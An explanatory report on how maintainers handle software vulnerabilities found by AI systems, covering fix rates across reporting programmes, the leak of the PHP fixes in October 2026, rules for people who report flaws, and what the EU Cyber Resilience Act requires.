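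Mozilla paid for nearly all of this work itself. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla says they worked long days over several months. PHP has far fewer people. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation's only full-time employee is its executive director, Elizabeth Barron.

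Whoever finds a suspected flaw can do some of the maintainers' work and still leave the decisions to them. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes an engineer who scanned other people's PHP projects. The engineer concentrated on writing test cases that reproduced each suspected flaw, and the maintainers decided whether it was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a mistake. Only one maintainer reacted badly. This is the engineer's own account of a single month, but dividing the work this way makes sense because an outsider can write a test, while the maintainer knows what the software is supposed to allow.

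### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues collected fix rates from programmes that report flaws in different ways. Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, sends a few selected reports. Project Zero, a team of human researchers at Google, worked in much the same way before language models could help. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated fuzzing services.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
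|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

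The programmes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that maintainers fix carefully chosen reports and ignore bulk ones. They cover different software, some of which has paid security staff. The flaws they report vary in severity, and maintainers reasonably leave minor ones until later. The reports also differ in age. Google announced Big Sleep's first finds in 2024, whereas Patch the Planet began in June 2026. Lbath and colleagues took its figures in November, so a report sent the week before would count as unfixed.

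Two rows from Anthropic are the most comparable because one company ran both efforts. Review by an outside firm may have made reports clearer and more credible, which would help explain the gap between 25 and 5 percent. But Anthropic may also have sent the reviewed reports earlier or chosen more serious flaws for review. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could randomly assign similar findings to either route and compare the results after the same number of days.

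False reports cannot account for most of the unfixed reports. Outside firms confirmed about nine in ten of the Mythos Preview findings they assessed, and HackerOne's customers judged 72 percent of 886 closed XBOW reports genuine. Low fix rates for bulk reports also predate AI, as syzbot's 26 percent fix rate shows.

Patch the Planet tests whether more help from the finder is enough to get vulnerabilities fixed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the programme begins by consulting each project's maintainer. Security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them, and help to write patches and tests. Even so, only about a quarter of the programme's reports had a fix by November. Lbath and colleagues also report that maintainers merged 69 percent of one programme's patches, apparently those from Patch the Planet. If every fix came from such a patch, the programme had submitted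 patches for only about 730 of its 2,118 findings. Writing good patches would then be a bigger obstacle than persuading maintainers to accept them.

When OpenAI launched the programme, it also said that its models found flaws faster than defenders across the industry could fix them and that patching was the new bottleneck, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

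Repair times seem more reassuring. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to software companies, gives the companies 120 days to fix each one. In a sample of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the yearly median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but that figure is based on 28 cases.

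That median includes only flaws that somebody fixed. If 25 of 100 reports took about 100 days each and the other 75 remained unfixed, the median would still be about 100 days. The sampled advisories also don't credit any AI system, so the steady median doesn't show how quickly companies deal with AI findings.

In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, but 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system. The AI reports may come with better tests, or the developers may give priority to the flaws they describe. Either way, Google can pay people to respond quickly, and many of the maintainers who receive bulk reports don't have the money to do that.

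### Rules for people who report flaws

One way to move work back to finders is to refuse reports without proof. Lbath and colleagues found two bug bounty programmes, run by Google and GitHub, that have adopted this rule, but no measurement of its effect. The case for the rule is strongest with memory-safety bugs, because a finder with a good harness already has a test file that a maintainer can run in minutes.

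The rule fits logic flaws less well, because a test cannot show what the program ought to permit. Requiring a crash would have excluded Firefox's wallpaper bug, and it would also exclude reports from careful readers who notice a missing check but cannot build an attack. In such cases, projects could accept a precise written argument that covers the input, the missing check and the harm. Including proof is also risky, because it is the part of a report that would most help an attacker who stole it.

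Lbath and colleagues also advise finders to attach a proposed fix, though they call this a deduction untested against the records. In April 2026, Lucas Holt similarly argued on the oss-security mailing list that anyone who publishes a flaw found with AI should at least have the AI write a possible patch instead of leaving the work to a stranger.

May (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that a simple patch can look good and hide a serious security problem. May's example was a 2006 change to OpenSSL in Debian, a version of Linux. A developer removed code that a checking tool had flagged, which removed almost all the randomness from the keys OpenSSL generated. Nobody noticed for more than a year and a half. A person wrote that patch, so the risk is not unique to AI, but a model can produce plausible patches much faster than maintainers can examine them.

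An attached patch therefore spares the maintainer from writing a fix, but the maintainer still has to judge whether it is right, and a tired volunteer may accept it too readily. The finder can reduce this risk by adding a test, explaining the cause separately from the patch, and stating whether a person has reviewed the explanation or the patch.

The Linux kernel's developers treat bugs found with a language model as already public. Keeping a bug secret protects users only while attackers don't know about it, and two finders can now report the same bug on the same day, as happened with PHP. Secrecy also limits how many people can help fix it.

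The objection is that a flaw that several companies could find is still unknown to most attackers. If a report is published without a fix, all of them can learn where to look, and phones and servers may take months to receive a kernel update. The rule also depends on how the reporter found the bug, which matters little to an attacker, and a model might easily find a flaw that a person first found by hand. A project could instead run a few widely available models on the affected code. If they found the flaw quickly, keeping it secret for long would offer little protection.

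OpenAI prefers a more organised way of keeping vulnerabilities secret. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *В PHP устранили критическую уязвимость, найденную ИИ-моделями* (2026) that the company wants to make the handling of the PHP flaws a standard procedure for critical vulnerabilities found by AI. PHP's developers worked for about two months with Calif, Wiz, the network company Cloudflare, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House.

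OpenAI already had an *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) for flaws it discovers in other organisations' software, including through AI analysis. It justified the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) by saying that such disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. The 2026 proposal is broader because it would involve governments and infrastructure companies as well as the finder and the maintainer.

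In the PHP case, this approach gave PHP's developers time to make a difficult repair and let Cloudflare prepare ways to block attacks before the announcement. But few projects can expect the White House to take an interest, and thousands of lesser flaws could not each have a coalition. Each additional participant could also leak the details. Governments pose a further risk, because some use unknown vulnerabilities for spying and might be tempted to use one before it is fixed.

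### How the PHP fix leaked

PHP planned to release its fixes at 14:00 UTC on 22 October 2026, but the plan failed over the course of about a day. Most of the times below come from the PHP Foundation's account, as reported by Mynavi News (2026) in *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱*. The time of the first demonstration attacks comes from Amazon.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
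| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP issues a warning and brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest demonstration attacks that Amazon found appear |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fixes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* says PHP had always planned to release on 21 October, but the date in the original leak was the 22nd, which supports the Foundation's version.

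One early leak came from a consultant using the name petecooper, who had no connection with the organisations involved. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that petecooper wanted to warn others to prepare for an urgent update. A contact, who had heard it from someone else, had said that there was no embargo, so the news reached petecooper without the instruction to keep it secret.

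Ordinary reporting tools do little to prevent this. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub's private security advisories have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the maintainer and reporter must agree on the timing in conversation and tell anyone who joins later.

Chainguard's failure was different. It had received the patches in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time, but it released them early. Tom's Hardware's article on staffing calls this an accident, but Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, has defended it as his decision. He said he had consulted several other researchers, released the fix to everyone, not only customers, and told the group immediately afterwards. The Foundation replied that attackers could compare the fixed software with the old version while most users still had no fix.

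The order of events suggests that Chainguard did not start the attacks. Demonstrations were circulating more than five hours before its release, and Calif's video had appeared about six hours before those. The release may still have helped attackers improve their methods. None of these leaks explains the attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the attempt came through a commercial anonymising network and was aimed at a decoy server. Whoever made the attempt may have learned of the flaw through an earlier private leak or found it independently.

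Richter also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that his company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Hindustan Times writes that "fixing an issue sets a timer for its exploitation", because anyone can study a repair, and AI makes that faster.

Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames companies that raced to confirm or reproduce the flaws first, and defends the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for who may share what. Akamai admits that the labels have no legal force and work only because participants want them to. Voluntary compliance is weak protection when a company can find the flaw itself, as Lorenc's team did, because the company can claim the finding as its own and an embargo binds it only if it agrees to join.

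The damage seems to have been smaller than people feared. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and Australia's cybersecurity agency took websites offline. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought the danger had been exaggerated, although the consultant Daniel Card noted that earlier break-ins might still be discovered. The flaws were hard to exploit on real servers, so the outcome doesn't show that a similar leak would be harmless.

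### Who has to understand the flaw

Before a permanent fix ships, somebody must understand the flaw well enough to predict which changes would remove it. The maintainer is usually the right person, because a repair can break programs that the finder has never seen. In 2024, each proposed repair for PHP's memory problem had a drawback, and choosing between them meant deciding which users should bear it. Neither an outside finder nor a model could make that decision. @IT reports that AI tools helped PHP's team check the 2026 reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the reports and chose the repairs. The project is now changing its procedures to let a majority vote decide when consensus fails.

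A finder should be able to say what an attacker controls, what goes wrong, and which rule the program breaks, but need not know the best repair. Someone who can only forward a model's explanation leaves the maintainer to work these things out, especially since such explanations are often wrong in important details.

Companies that distribute software need to know which of their versions contain the flaw and whether the repair works in each. This was a large job for PHP, because almost 73 percent of installations used versions that the project no longer supported. PHP published minimal source-code repairs for three of those versions, but somebody still had to build, test and install them. A finder who reports a flaw only in the latest release leaves others to investigate the older versions.

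AI developers need to know how often their models' reports are wrong, but they don't need to understand every flaw reported. They also hold records of the search that could help a maintainer see what the model tested. An AI developer that sends reports itself is also the finder and should do the finder's share of the work.

Public bodies need to know how dangerous a flaw is and what users can do about it. The EU's emergency response team advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider isolating their websites, and had to decide on that advice before the fixes were public. The team did not need to understand PHP's clean-up code, but it depended on an accurate account from people who did.

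An emergency can justify a fix that nobody fully understands. If attackers are already using a flaw, switching off the affected feature may protect people while the maintainers look for the cause. But Japan's emergency response centre warned that the temporary measures for PHP covered only particular routes of attack. After such a fix, the maintainers should keep the report open until they can explain why the flaw occurs.

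If a project has no one who can check, explain and fix what AI finds, another accurate report will not help. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders and bounty programmes pay for review, patches and repairs to older versions before paying for more findings.

### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) places most duties on manufacturers, those who sell software or connected devices under their own name. As adopted in 2024, it has required them since 11 September 2026 to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. All three go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

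The duty to report applies only to flaws that have been exploited, so a company that found 271 flaws in its own product and knew of no attacks would have nothing to report under this rule. Even the PHP case is uncertain, because the Act requires reliable evidence that someone exploited a system without its owner's permission, and Amazon's 17 October record shows an attempt against a decoy.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and maintain a policy for coordinated disclosure. If they find a flaw in an open-source component of their product, they must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix they have written. This comes close to a legal version of the rule that finders should attach a fix, but it applies only to components that the manufacturer uses.

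The Act mostly leaves out volunteers who write free software outside any business. Organisations that support open-source software used commercially count as "stewards" under the Act, with lighter duties and no fines. The PHP Foundation may be one.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, even if no one has exploited them. Officials learn of flaws earlier this way, but the government also gets a list of unfixed ones.

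The EU Act lets researchers and AI developers voluntarily report flaws in other people's software. It doesn't require them to check their reports first, supply proof, or help fix the flaws.
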